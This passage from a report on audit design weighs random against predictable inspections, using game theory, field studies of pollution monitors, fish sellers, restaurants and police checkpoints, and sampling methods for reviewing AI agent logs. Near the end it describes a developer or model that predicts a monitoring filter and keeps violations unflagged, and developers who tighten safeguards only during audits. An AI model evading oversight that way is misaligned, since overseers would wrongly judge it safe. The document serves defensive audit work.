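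If the auditor always examines B, an adversary does harm of 10 in A. Moving one percentage point of the probability of examination from B to A reduces that expected harm by 0.1. It also raises the expected harm from an accident by 0.01, because examining A prevents 2 and examining B prevents 3. If s is the probability that the threat is an adversary rather than an accident, the move is worthwhile when 0.1s is greater than 0.01(1 − s), so s must exceed 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

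Above that threshold, the auditor should keep moving probability to A until the odds are 60 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and zero for C. The adversary can then do harm of 4 in A, 3.6 in B or 4 in C, so protecting A further achieves nothing unless the auditor also protects C. To reduce M from 4 to 3.9, the auditor has to add 1 percentage point to A and 2.5 to C, and take 3.5 from B. This raises the expected harm from an accident by

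0.035 × 3 − 0.01 × 2 − 0.025 × 1.2 = 0.055.

The change is worthwhile if 0.1s is greater than 0.055(1 − s), so s must exceed 11/31, or about 35 per cent. Above that, the auditor should go all the way to probabilities of 61.3, 35.5 and 3.2 per cent, which are best when an adversary is certain.

| Plan | s = 5% | s = 20% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4.29 | 4.56 | 5.10 |
| Always B | 3.54 | 4.56 | 6.60 |
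| 60%, 40%, 0% | 3.81 | 3.84 | 3.90 |
| Best odds against an adversary | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |

A mistake about s does much more harm in one direction than in the other. Always examining B is 0.67 better than the full lottery if the failure is certainly an accident, but 6.13 worse if it is certainly strategic. Odds of 60 and 40 per cent are never more than 0.13 worse than the full lottery, so they are a sensible choice for an auditor with only a vague idea of s.

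The thresholds depend on where accidents happen. If the accident probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, most of the expected harm would come from A, which is also the area an adversary finds most tempting. Always examining A would then be best until s reached about 35 per cent.

### Budgets too small to deter everyone

Randomising can also fail against developers who do respond, if it spreads the auditor's effort too thinly. In the earlier example, the auditor has two audits for ten developers, and deterring a developer takes a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If tests find only half of all violations, each developer must face a 40 per cent chance of an audit, but spreading two audits evenly across ten developers gives each only a 20 per cent chance.

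Drawing from all ten developers gives each only a 20 per cent chance of being selected, which deters none of them. The auditor could instead announce a pool of five and draw two after the developers have acted. As before, the table assumes that developers comply when they are indifferent.

| Plan | Chance of an audit | Developers deterred | Violations found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced list of two | 100% for two | 2 | 0 |
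| Announced pool of five | 40% for five | 5 | 0 |
| Draw over all ten | 20% for ten | 0 | 1 |

Of the three plans, only the one that deters nobody finds any violations, so an agency that judged itself by the violations it found would choose the worst plan.

The auditor has to publish the names in the pool and keep the draw secret. If the developers knew that a pool of five existed but not who was in it, each would estimate its chance of an audit at 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent, and all ten would again break the rule. Developers outside an announced pool know they won't be audited, so the auditor should fill the pool with the developers whose violations would do the most harm.

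Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes a similar argument about school exams. He concludes that incentives should be concentrated when people find it hard to respond to them, so pupils who find learning hard should be told exactly what the exam requires.

Suppose a course has ten topics, the exam covers two, and a pupil loses 10 points for each examined topic that he or she hasn't learned. If the exam could cover any two of the ten, learning a topic saves an average of 2 points. A pupil for whom the effort of learning a topic is as bad as losing 1 point therefore learns all ten, but a pupil for whom it is as bad as losing 3 points learns none. The second pupil would learn two topics if the teacher announced which two the exam would cover. The teacher would do better still to announce six topics and draw the two from those, because the pupil would then learn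 all six, each saving an average of 3.33 points.

This calculation assumes that the topics are equally valuable, that pupils learn each one completely or not at all, and that only the exam motivates them. For an AI developer, the effort of learning corresponds to the cost of safety work. A small company with two safety engineers might fix six behaviours that an auditor names, but do nothing if the auditor secretly chooses which of forty behaviours to test. A larger company might fix all forty if each fix costs little compared with the penalty.

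Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, study how best to divide police effort among people who appear identical. In their example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose them at random, nobody is certain to be caught, so 50 people commit a crime. If 50 citizens have brown eyes and 50 have blue, the police can instead announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. Then only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes commit a crime.

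In the general model, people gain different amounts from a crime. The police know how these gains vary across the population but can't tell who has the most to gain. They divide people into groups and announce a probability of checking each group, which they commit to. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police need at most two groups. Two groups are better than one if a small increase in the chance of a check deters few people and a large increase deters many. The ten identical developers are an extreme case, because a 39 per cent chance of an audit deters none of them and a 40 per cent chance deters them all. If a low chance of a check deters most people, and each further increase deters fewer, it is better to give everyone the same chance of being checked.

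Eeckhout and colleagues criticise Lazear's scheme for leaving part of the material with no chance of being tested. Suppose that five of ten developers would comply at a 10 per cent chance of an audit, three at 30 per cent and two only at 60 per cent, and that the auditor can't tell which is which. Spreading two audits evenly gives each developer a 20 per cent chance and deters five. The auditor could instead announce a 30 per cent chance for five developers chosen by lot and a 10 per cent chance for the other five. This also takes two audits, but on average it deters 80 per cent of the first group and half of the second, or 6.5 developers in total. If the auditor gave everyone in a single pool an equal chance and never audited the rest, it would deter no more than five on average, whatever the size of the pool.

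All these results require that people can't move between groups. Citizens can't easily change their eye colour, but a developer outside this year's pool could bring forward a risky release. An auditor who announces pools should therefore keep each one in place long enough that delaying or rushing a release to avoid an audit would put the developer at a significant disadvantage.

Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory with police data from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003. The police announced radar checks on a section of highway during a six-hour period. The announcements followed a fairly mechanical rotation, which the police set at least a month ahead. Drivers had an estimated 20 to 24 per cent chance of being monitored on an announced section, compared with 1 to 2 per cent otherwise. After adjustments for traffic, holidays and time of year, announcements reduced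 the share of drivers speeding by 2 to 16 per cent, depending on the road and the method. On the road with the smallest reductions, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

These are modest reductions for such a large increase in monitoring. The police's behaviour fits the theory better. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of tickets they could issue more than doubled, and they announced about five times as many checks. The chance of being monitored during an announcement stayed at roughly a quarter on the main road studied. As the theory predicts, the police enlarged the closely watched group without watching it more closely. In the example with ten developers, an auditor with money for a third audit should likewise enlarge the pool from five to seven.

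The Belgian police could use the radar at little cost but had limited capacity to process tickets. An AI auditor may be in a similar position if software can scan every transcript but a person must investigate each suspicious one. Eeckhout and colleagues show that such a limit strengthens the argument for crackdowns, because people deterred by a crackdown create no cases to process.

An auditor with a small budget may also do best to concentrate on one kind of claim. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* studies applicants who can exaggerate what they are entitled to. In its two-type example, a low claim earns 1, a high claim earns 2, and an applicant caught making a false high claim pays a penalty of 4. If the auditor can check no more than a quarter of the applicants, there is an equilibrium in which everyone makes the high claim. The paper assumes that the worst equilibrium will occur,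 and proves that the auditor should then spend its whole budget on high claims, since nobody gains by falsely making a low one. If AI developers classified their own models and those labelled low-risk faced lighter rules, an auditor should likewise concentrate on the models labelled low-risk, and choose at random which of those to check.

### Other reasons to fix the plan

An auditor who wants to know whether a new model is safer than the last one has good reason to give both the same test cases. Suppose the old model passes 80 per cent of 400 cases and the new one passes 84 per cent. If the auditor drew a separate random sample for each model, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 2.7 points and could easily be due to chance. If both models faced the same 400 cases, with 6 per cent passed only by the new model and 2 per cent passed only by the old one, the standard error falls to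 1.4 points. Separate samples would need about 1,500 cases per model to match that precision.

An auditor can get this benefit from a random list by drawing it once and reusing it. But reuse gradually reveals the list, so an apparent trend in safety may only show that the developer has prepared for the test. To check for this, an auditor could reuse 300 cases and add 100 newly drawn ones in each audit. If a model's pass rate rises to 95 per cent on the old cases but stays at 82 per cent on the new ones, the auditor should distrust the trend.

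A regular schedule also keeps information up to date. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that can learn a firm's quality through costly inspections and a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality. Such a regulator may want current information as well as good behaviour. If it inspects every three months, its latest result is on average 1.5 months old. If it makes the same number of inspections at completely random times, the average age is three months, because random timing leaves some long gaps. But random timing also stops the firm from predicting inspections, whereas a firm inspected yesterday under the regular schedule knows that the next inspection is three months away. The regulator could limit both the long gaps and the predictability by inspecting on a random day within each quarter.

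A fixed plan can also save money on preparation. An auditor that always examines the same area can reuse its tests and keep specialists in that field, while starting in a new area may require new staff and research. An auditor that draws lots can avoid preparing for every area by making the draw early, keeping the result secret and preparing only for the area drawn, but its tests may still be worse than a specialist's. Against an adversary in the three-area example, a generalist who draws lots still does better than a specialist who always examines A, provided the generalist's tests find more than the 40 per cent of failures calculated earlier. Against accidents, however, the specialist's better tests keep their full value. If the auditor always examines B, lowering d from 1 to 0.6 raises the expected harm from 3.2 to 4.4.

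Some failures are so serious that an auditor may never want to leave them unchecked. Suppose the harm in A were 100 instead of 10. The best odds would then be 94.3 per cent for A and 5.7 per cent for B, with an expected harm of 5.66, compared with 6 if the auditor always examined A. Most auditors would rightly examine A every time rather than accept a 5.7 per cent chance of missing a catastrophe to reduce the average harm by 0.34. They can still vary their methods within A so that the developer can't train for the exact test. The list of compulsory checks should be short, because each one leaves less effort for other areas.

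Companies may object that random audits undermine legal certainty, but legal certainty mainly requires a company to know what it must do, and it can know that without knowing when someone will check. Crackdowns do deliberately treat similar people differently. Equal odds are still fairer than a permanent list of two companies, because every company faces the same risk before the draw. The auditor can also publish the odds. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* finds that an auditor does as well by setting the odds in advance as by adjusting them after seeing everyone's reports, if no single applicant can noticeably change the overall pattern and penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments.

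The simplest reason to announce a test is that it measures everything that matters. If an agreed list of 5,000 dangerous requests is complete and software can try them all, the auditor doesn't have to choose which to test. A developer that trains its model to refuse all 5,000 has done what the auditor wanted. Complete coverage can still fail, as it does against the shrunken samples in Burnat and Davidson's simulation. Complete lists are also rare, because users can phrase a dangerous request in countless ways. An auditor who can cover every area of risk will usually still have to sample within each one.

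### Plans that are partly fixed

Most of these objections apply to only part of a plan, so an auditor can fix that part and randomise the rest. Suppose the auditor in the three-area example can examine two areas and has perfect tests. It always examines A and picks the second area at random, choosing B with a probability of 60 per cent and C with 40 per cent. The adversary can then cause an expected harm of 2.4 in either B (6 × 0.4) or C (4 × 0.6).

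| Plan with two examinations | Expected harm | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always A and B | 4 | 4 |
| Always A, then B or C by lot | 2.4 | 6 |
| Best odds over all pairs | 1.94 | 10 |

The mixed plan gains more than three-quarters of what the full lottery would, and rules out a harm of 10.

An auditor can also fix the number of checks of each kind and draw the individual items at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies this to a model's answers, grouped by the model's confidence in them. It compares several ways of dividing a fixed number of human reviews among the groups, using simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. A model might be confident in 80 per cent of its answers, of which 95 per cent are correct, and unsure about the other 20 per cent, of which half are correct. With 100 reviews, a simple random sample would estimate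 this model's overall accuracy with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Fixing the sample at 80 confident answers and 20 unsure ones would reduce this to 3.0. Fixing it at 64 confident answers and 36 unsure ones would reduce it to 2.7, because correctness varies more among the unsure answers. To choose this last division, the auditor needs a rough estimate of each group's accuracy, which a small pilot can provide.

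The scheduler in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* first chooses which kinds of check to buy, based on their cost and how likely each is to catch a problem, and then randomises which of the agent's claims to check. The first step needs no secrecy if every kind of check is hard to fool. The paper's shortcut for that step, which buys the checks with the best value for money first, can go wrong when the budget is small. With a budget of 10, it would buy a check that costs 6 and catches 60 per cent of problems, leaving too little for either of two checks that cost 5 and catch 50 per cent each. Together, those two would have caught 75 per cent if their misses were independent.

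The Digital Services Act, the European law that regulates large online platforms, already sets a fixed schedule. As Burnat and Davidson describe, it requires transparency reports every six months and an independent audit every year. An auditor could keep this schedule and, once the company has filed its figures, choose at random which ones to verify. The July 2026 revision of Burnat and Davidson's benchmark includes a run in which the auditor keeps its random schedule private. In that run, the firm that had previously shown honest figures in every checked round can no longer do so.

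The Belgian police combined the two approaches. They announced which section of highway they would monitor and during which six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic, the exact place or the hours within that period. On those days they also held back one of their two radar machines for possible unannounced checks elsewhere, so drivers on other roads couldn't be sure that nobody was watching.

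## What happened where inspections were predictable?

Game theory predicts that people who can foresee an inspection will behave better during it than at other times. This is hard to test, because inspectors normally see only what happens while they are inspecting. Researchers have therefore used satellite readings, undercover shopping trips, accident reports and the order in which inspectors visit restaurants. Most of this evidence favours surprise inspections, but some predictable schedules also worked, and in one trial extra inspections brought no measurable benefit.

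### Air pollution on unmonitored days

Many air monitors in the United States measure particle pollution on only one day in six. A monitor costs about $21,000 a year to run on that schedule and about $41,000 to run daily. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the monitoring calendar on its website before each year began. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to study pollution on the other five days.

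In the areas around 1,193 sites that monitored particle pollution every sixth day, pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on an average unmonitored day than on a monitored one, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution stayed level through the unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored one. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause.

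Sites with daily monitoring showed no such pattern. Zou also followed 490 sites where monitoring on the six-day schedule ended. The national calendar still showed when those monitors would have run, so he could compare the same days before and after. The difference in pollution between scheduled monitoring days and other days was about 2.1 per cent while the monitors operated, and it disappeared after they were removed. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and barely changed on the others, which suggests that someone had been reducing it on monitored days rather than moving it to other days.

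The gap exceeded 7 per cent after months in which a county's fine-particle pollution had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and was close to zero after months of clean air. If pollution at ground level also varied by 7 per cent, the true average would be about 15.3 when a monitor that ran one day in six recorded 14.5, a difference that could change a regulator's decision.

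Zou suspects that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. The EPA judges whole counties, and local agencies see the previous month's readings, which factories usually don't. They also issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, a warning was 10 per cent more likely to begin on a monitored day.

The warnings are good evidence that some local governments took the schedule into account, but they can't explain most of the gap. They were only about 0.1 percentage points more likely on a monitored day, so even if each warning had halved pollution, the average reduction would have been about 0.05 per cent. Counties with the largest gaps often had many wood-product manufacturers. These manufacturers tend to run below full capacity and may find it easier to adjust production, but Zou didn't observe individual factories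 doing so.

A public schedule did much less harm where monitors ran every third day. The gap there was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gap half as large as the one at six-day sites. More frequent checks may therefore remove much of the need for surprise. However, Zou did find a significant response around three-day sites that were far from any daily monitor.

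### Missing readings

A 2025 report by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, is less reassuring about three-day sites. *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* reports that fine-particle pollution was on average 9 per cent higher when these sites' monitors were offline, compared with 4 per cent higher at daily sites. Paul Bergstrand explained in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026) that the evaluators used satellite and model data for the comparison.

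The two analyses define their groups of days differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zou compared days when monitoring was scheduled with days when it wasn't. The Inspector General compared days when a monitor was online with days when it was offline, and a monitor can be offline on a day when it should have been running. The published calendar can't explain the 4 per cent gap at daily sites, because those monitors have no scheduled days off.

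The Inspector General also found that 35.7 per cent of intermittent sites had worse air on average when they were offline. If every small difference counted, that share would be unremarkable, because chance alone would put about half of all sites in that group. The gap could still be serious, because correcting for it would have moved 18 per cent of the sites with worse offline air from meeting the air standard to failing it. The Inspector General says the results do not indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

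The EPA agreed to restrict the calendar to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and to screen for suspicious gaps using other measurements. Restricting the calendar makes it harder for factories to time their emissions. But these agencies still have the calendar, and some of them may have an interest in good readings.

Local agencies can also skip a reading. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped more often on days when local governments had forecast bad air and issued an alert. They started with a Jersey City monitor that was suspected of having been shut down deliberately during a 2013 traffic jam. That monitor took 33 per cent fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. This timing doesn't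 prove intent at any one monitor. A secret or random schedule would not prevent skipped readings, because the operator can check the forecast before deciding whether to take the reading.

### Fish sellers in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fish service to test different ways of enforcing the ban in 2015. They studied 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between street markets during the week, and randomly assigned 83 of them to receive inspections. Vendors caught selling hake lost the fish and had to pay $200, about two weeks' earnings.

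A second lottery decided whether inspectors kept to a regular weekly schedule or changed the day from week to week. A third decided whether a circuit received one visit a week or more, usually two. To measure illegal sales, mystery shoppers made about 900 visits to try to buy hake. Neither the inspectors nor the shoppers knew which treatment each market was receiving.

Hake became harder to buy even in the comparison markets, so the table shows the additional fall, in percentage points, in the share of stalls that sold it. That share includes stalls selling hake that vendors had hidden or frozen.

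| Treatment | Additional fall | Cost of programme | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable inspections | 6.0 | $62,900 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable inspections | 19.2 | $69,190 | $4.51 |
| Frequent inspections | 7.0 | $99,614 | $17.79 |
| Weekly inspections | 16.2 | $53,476 | $4.13 |
| Information campaign | 13 | $16,214 | $4.98 |

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found that unpredictable inspections worked better than predictable ones, whose effect they couldn't distinguish from zero. If predictability made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 4 per cent of the time. Vendors seem to have learned which markets the inspectors visited and sold their hake at the others. The unpredictable schedule cost 10 per cent more because inspectors had to be available for longer, but its cost per fish saved was about a third of the predictable schedule's.

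Frequent visits appear to have backfired because vendors learned from them how to evade the inspectors. Some vendors hid hake in a cooler. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, an excuse that inspectors often accepted. By the end of the month, nearly 70 per cent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of these tricks.

Each visit therefore led vendors to expect more visits, but it also lowered the chance that a later visit would find their hake. Suppose a vendor sells illegal fish only if the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent. If an inspector comes on 25 per cent of days and always finds the illegal fish, the vendor complies. If visits double to 50 per cent of days but the vendor has learned to hide the fish, so that the inspector finds it on only 35 per cent of visits, the chance of being caught falls to 17.5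 per cent and the vendor starts selling again.

Air monitors are harder to game in this way because a filter collects whatever particles pass through it. This may be why frequent monitoring seemed to help in Zou's data but not in Chile.

The evidence on frequency is weaker than the evidence on predictability. Even if frequency made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the trial 28 per cent of the time. The trial also lasted only a month. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, frequent visits work better at first, then worse while vendors are learning, and better again in the long run. J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* therefore overstates the evidence when it describes less frequent enforcement as more effective.

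The extra visits do look like poor value. If both frequencies had reduced sales by 13 points, the average for all inspections, each fish saved would have cost $5.14 with weekly visits and $9.58 with frequent ones.

The information campaign used letters, flyers and posters to ask residents not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales by about as much as the average inspection programme and cost less per fish, $4.98 compared with $6.05. Vendors who faced only the campaign didn't hide or freeze their hake, because those tricks fool inspectors but don't make customers want the fish. Unpredictable inspections cost slightly less per fish than the campaign, but the estimated effects are too imprecise to rank the two with confidence. Combining the campaign with inspections did not reduce sales noticeably further.

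The Chilean government chose to expand the campaign, which is easier to run and doesn't need constant revision as vendors adapt. It has since run similar campaigns for three other species. J-PAL reports that the fish service also made its inspections of the most important markets less predictable.

### Restaurants under one roof

An inspector can lose the element of surprise partway through a visit. Many casinos, hotels and shopping malls in Las Vegas contain several restaurants, and a health inspector often checks more than one on the same visit. The first gets almost no warning, but the others may hear that an inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compared how the same restaurants performed when they were inspected first and when they were inspected later in a visit.

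The data cover 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 restaurants between 2014 and 2020. When a restaurant came first, inspectors gave it 21 per cent more demerits, the penalty points that determine its hygiene grade. They also found 31 per cent more critical violations, those most directly related to food poisoning and injury. In a simple comparison of all inspections, first ones had 46 per cent more demerits than later ones, so more than half of that difference came from other factors, such as which restaurants tended to go first.

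The effect came mainly from violations that staff could correct quickly. Makofske found no significant difference for imminent health hazards, which are rare and often can't be fixed within hours. A short warning apparently gave restaurants time to tidy up but not to fix their most serious problems.

Inspectors chose the order of their visits, so the result could be misleading if they tended to start with whichever restaurant looked worst that day. Makofske reports tests that weigh against this explanation, and against the possibility that inspectors got tired and found less on later visits. Even a restaurant visited first knew it would receive at least one routine inspection a year, so the study measures the effect of a short warning, not of inspections as a whole.

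Randomising the visit date wouldn't solve this problem, because the warning comes after the inspector arrives. Makofske suggests sending a team to inspect several restaurants at once.

### Police checkpoints in Rajasthan

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, tested fixed and rotating checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. After a pilot in 2010, the main phase in 2011 covered 183 police stations serving about 30 million people. Police chiefs first ranked the three best places in their areas to catch drunk drivers. A lottery then assigned some stations to keep their checkpoints at the top-ranked place and others to rotate them among all three on random days. A third group ran no campaign.

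Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. Police at the fixed sites caught fewer drunk drivers as the weeks passed, but the number caught at rotating sites held steady, which suggests that drivers had learned to avoid the fixed sites. In areas with rotating checkpoints, accidents remained lower for 90 days after the campaign ended.

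The trial does not isolate the effect of surprise, because rotation both made checkpoints harder to predict and put police on three roads instead of one. A published rotation might have achieved some of the same benefit. The accident reports also didn't record whether anyone had been drinking. Checkpoints had previously been so rare that surveyors saw them on only 7 of 925 nights at the comparison stations, so rotation might have less effect where checks are already regular.

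Banerjee and colleagues used the results to fit a model of how drivers learn, and then simulated other campaigns with it. Given what drivers in Rajasthan believed at the start, the best campaign lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that police might be on any of the roads. If drivers had correctly understood how intense and how long the campaign would be, the best one would have lasted only 20 days, with 90 per cent of the checkpoints on the drivers' preferred road. Its main purpose would then be to show drivers that a crackdown had begun.

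This is the clearest evidence here against spreading checks widely, although it comes from a simulation, not the trial itself. It agrees with the theory of crackdowns, in which concentrated, openly announced enforcement can deter more people than thinly spread enforcement. Banerjee and colleagues also cite several policing studies in which crime didn't simply move away from heavily patrolled places. In Bogotá, for example, property crime seems to have shifted to other streets, but violent crime mostly did not. Predictable checks can therefore work when offenders can't or won't go elsewhere.

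### Applying the evidence to AI audits

None of these field studies examined AI audits. Burnat and Davidson's work on compliance monitoring and Truong and colleagues' work on evaluation do concern AI, but both use theory and simulation rather than trials with real developers. An auditor therefore can't use the percentages from air monitoring or restaurant hygiene to estimate the effect of surprise AI audits. The field studies are more useful for identifying kinds of evasion that developers could copy.

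A city can reduce pollution for one day, but a model that helps with hacking will keep doing so unless the developer changes something. Testing the model without warning therefore adds little if the auditor already has a copy of it. The safeguards around the model are easier to change. A developer could tighten the filters that block dangerous requests, or assign more staff to watch its AI agents, for the week of an audit and then go back to normal. Makofske's results suggest that surprise visits would be most useful for checking these safeguards.

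Retraining a model to remove a weakness usually takes longer than tightening a filter. An auditor who wants to influence retraining may need to keep secret for months which areas will be tested, and hiding only the test date would not be enough.

Developers are also better informed than drivers or fish vendors. Thousands of drivers each saw a small part of the police campaign, but an AI developer can keep records of every audit it undergoes and usually has to arrange the auditor's access. The lasting fall in accidents in Rajasthan probably depended partly on drivers not knowing that the checkpoints had ended, whereas a developer would know when its auditor had left.

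In the simulation with well-informed drivers, the police should concentrate their checkpoints in one area, largely because this makes the campaign visible. An AI auditor doesn't need to concentrate its work for that reason, because a developer that has signed an audit contract already knows that an audit is coming.

The warning from Chile about frequent visits applies more directly, because a developer can learn from repeated audits what to prepare for. There are few auditors and they may use similar methods, so what a developer learns from one could help it prepare for another. Doubling the number of audits might achieve little unless the auditors also changed their tests.

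Mu and colleagues' findings are relevant wherever the developer controls access. If a developer can postpone a check after an internal incident, the auditor may see only the weeks without incidents, however well it randomises the dates. The auditor should at least record every refusal and delay, and later compare their dates with those of known incidents.

An auditor could measure the value of surprise by randomly choosing which checks of a developer's safeguards come with a month's notice and which come with none. Randomising whole companies would not give a clear answer because there are too few of them. Even the Chilean trial, with 106 circuits, left the question of inspection frequency open. Randomising individual checks would provide more data, but a developer that received one surprise check might become more careful everywhere, which would hide some of the effect. The auditor would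 also need to measure what happens between checks, as Zou did with satellites, for example by using tamper-proof logs of when each filter was active.

Predictable inspections can also distort later decisions about whom to inspect. Makofske points out that a regulator who targets firms with poor records may end up pursuing those least able to anticipate inspections instead of the worst offenders. An AI auditor that chose its next checks based on past findings could make the same mistake, repeatedly checking a careless developer while giving less attention to one that had prepared for every visit.

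## How should random sampling be combined with following up suspicions?

An auditor who follows up suspicions usually finds more problems per hour than one who samples at random, but learns little about items that looked innocent. A developer may also know how to make a violation look innocent. Most audits therefore need both methods. The right mix depends on what the auditor wants to learn and whether the developer can influence what looks suspicious.

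### What a random sample can establish

Suppose an AI agent has produced a log of 10,000 outputs, and 20 of them break a safety rule. The auditor has time to review 500, and a review always recognises a violation. If the auditor draws the 500 at random, each violation has a 5 per cent chance of being among them. The auditor misses all 20 with a probability of about 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36 per cent, and finds at least one with a probability of 64 per cent. For N outputs, K violations and n reviews, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

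1 − (1 − n/N)<sup>K</sup>.

If a review recognises a violation only with probability d, n/N becomes d × n/N. At d = 0.5, the chance of detection falls from 64 to 40 per cent. Even with perfect reviews, a 95 per cent chance would require about 1,400 reviews, nearly three times the budget.

The auditor therefore has a more than one-in-three chance of finding no violations in 500 random reviews of this log. A clean sample puts a likely upper limit on the violation rate, but doesn't show that the log is clean. If a fraction r of outputs are violations, the probability that 500 random reviews find none is about (1 − r)<sup>500</sup>, which drops to 5 per cent when r is 0.6 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.6 per cent, or 60 violations in 10,000 outputs. The true number, 20, is well within that limit. After n clean reviews,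 the limit is approximately 3/n, or 3/(dn) if reviews catch only a fraction d of violations, so at d = 0.5 the auditor could claim only that the rate is below 1.2 per cent.

Random sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. By the same approximation, to show that a failure occurs less than once in a million outputs, an auditor must review about three million outputs without finding one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a behaviour this rare could still occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model.

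### Weighting by the odds

The auditor can give suspicious outputs a higher chance of review than the rest. Suppose a software filter flags 400 of the 10,000 outputs as suspicious, and these include 12 of the 20 violations. If the auditor draws 250 of the flagged outputs and 250 of the other 9,600, each flagged output has a 62.5 per cent chance of review and each of the others has a 2.6 per cent chance.

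This sample contains 7.7 violations on average, or 1.5 per cent of the 500 reviews, while the true rate is 0.2 per cent. To correct the estimate, the auditor divides each violation by its chance of selection. A violation from the flagged group counts as 1/0.625 = 1.6 violations, and one from the rest counts as 38.4. On average the auditor finds 7.5 violations in the flagged group and 0.21 in the rest, so the estimate is 7.5 × 1.6 + 0.21 × 38.4 = 20, the correct total.

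The correction works because an output sampled with probability p counts 1/p times when selected, so it contributes p × 1/p = 1 on average. It fails only for outputs that have no chance of selection. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives this proof for robot testing, with two warnings that also apply to AI audits. The estimate is correct on average for any positive probabilities, but its precision depends on the ones the tester chose. It also describes only the pool that the tester sampled, which may differ from real use. If a developer leaves its worst transcripts out of the log, no weighting can correct for their absence.

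The estimate becomes erratic when some outputs have a very small chance of being drawn. Suppose the auditor reviews all 400 flagged outputs and draws only 100 of the others, so that a violation among those 100 counts as 96. About 92 per cent of the time, the auditor finds none there and estimates a total of 12. In nearly every other case, the auditor finds one and estimates 108. The average is still 20, but no single audit produces an estimate near that. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), which uses an audited sample to correct for measurement errors, warns of this instability. It does not settle how to estimate the odds when experts chose the items or someone collected them opportunistically. An auditor who lets experts pick some of the outputs should therefore leave those out of the weighted estimate and record the odds for all the others before drawing.

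The odds of testing each task can change during an audit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a procedure in which the tester shifts effort between tasks from round to round and weights the results to represent one fixed mix of tasks. The tester can also use an automatic judge for most outputs and check some against the truth to correct the judge's errors.

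### A random floor under a targeted plan

If the violations are accidents, reviewing the 400 outputs flagged by the filter finds 12 violations, while reviewing 500 random outputs finds one on average. In that case, an auditor whose only aim is to get violations fixed should start with the flagged outputs.

A developer or model that can predict what the filter will flag could keep all 20 violations outside the flagged group. An auditor who reviews only flagged outputs will find none of them, and may report that the system is safe. If the auditor also reviews 100 random outputs from the other 9,600, the chance of finding at least one violation rises from zero to about 19 per cent. This *random floor* gives every output a minimum chance of being reviewed, however innocent it looks.

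The table compares ways of dividing the reviews. The second and third columns assume that the filter works as before, with 12 of the 20 violations in the flagged group. The last column assumes that an adversary has kept all 20 out of that group.

| Reviews | Violations found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total | Chance of finding any if all 20 are unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from the whole log | 1.0 | 19.5 | 64% |
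| 100 flagged, 400 others | 3.3 | 14.8 | 57% |
| 250 flagged, 250 others | 7.7 | 17.5 | 41% |
| 400 flagged, 100 others | 12.1 | 27.6 | 19% |
| 400 flagged only | 12.0 | no valid estimate | 0% |

An auditor who wants to find violations loses nothing by moving the last 100 reviews from a simple random sample to a floor, since the flagged outputs have run out by then. Each review added to the floor beyond those 100 leaves a flagged output unread. An auditor who mainly wants to know how common violations are does best by reviewing about 100 flagged outputs and 400 others. That division also gives a 57 per cent chance of catching the evasive adversary.

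A 19 per cent chance of detection is low for one audit, but it rises over repeated audits. If the adversary hides 20 violations in each of ten such logs and the auditor draws a fresh random sample of 100 from each, the auditor has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Detection may also not need to be certain to deter. For a developer with the 20 per cent deterrence threshold from the earlier example, 107 random reviews would be enough.

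The floor gives much less protection against a small number of violations. If the adversary hides five instead of 20, the chance that 100 random reviews find one is only 5 per cent. For a failure so serious that a single case matters, the auditor needs a compulsory check or a better filter.

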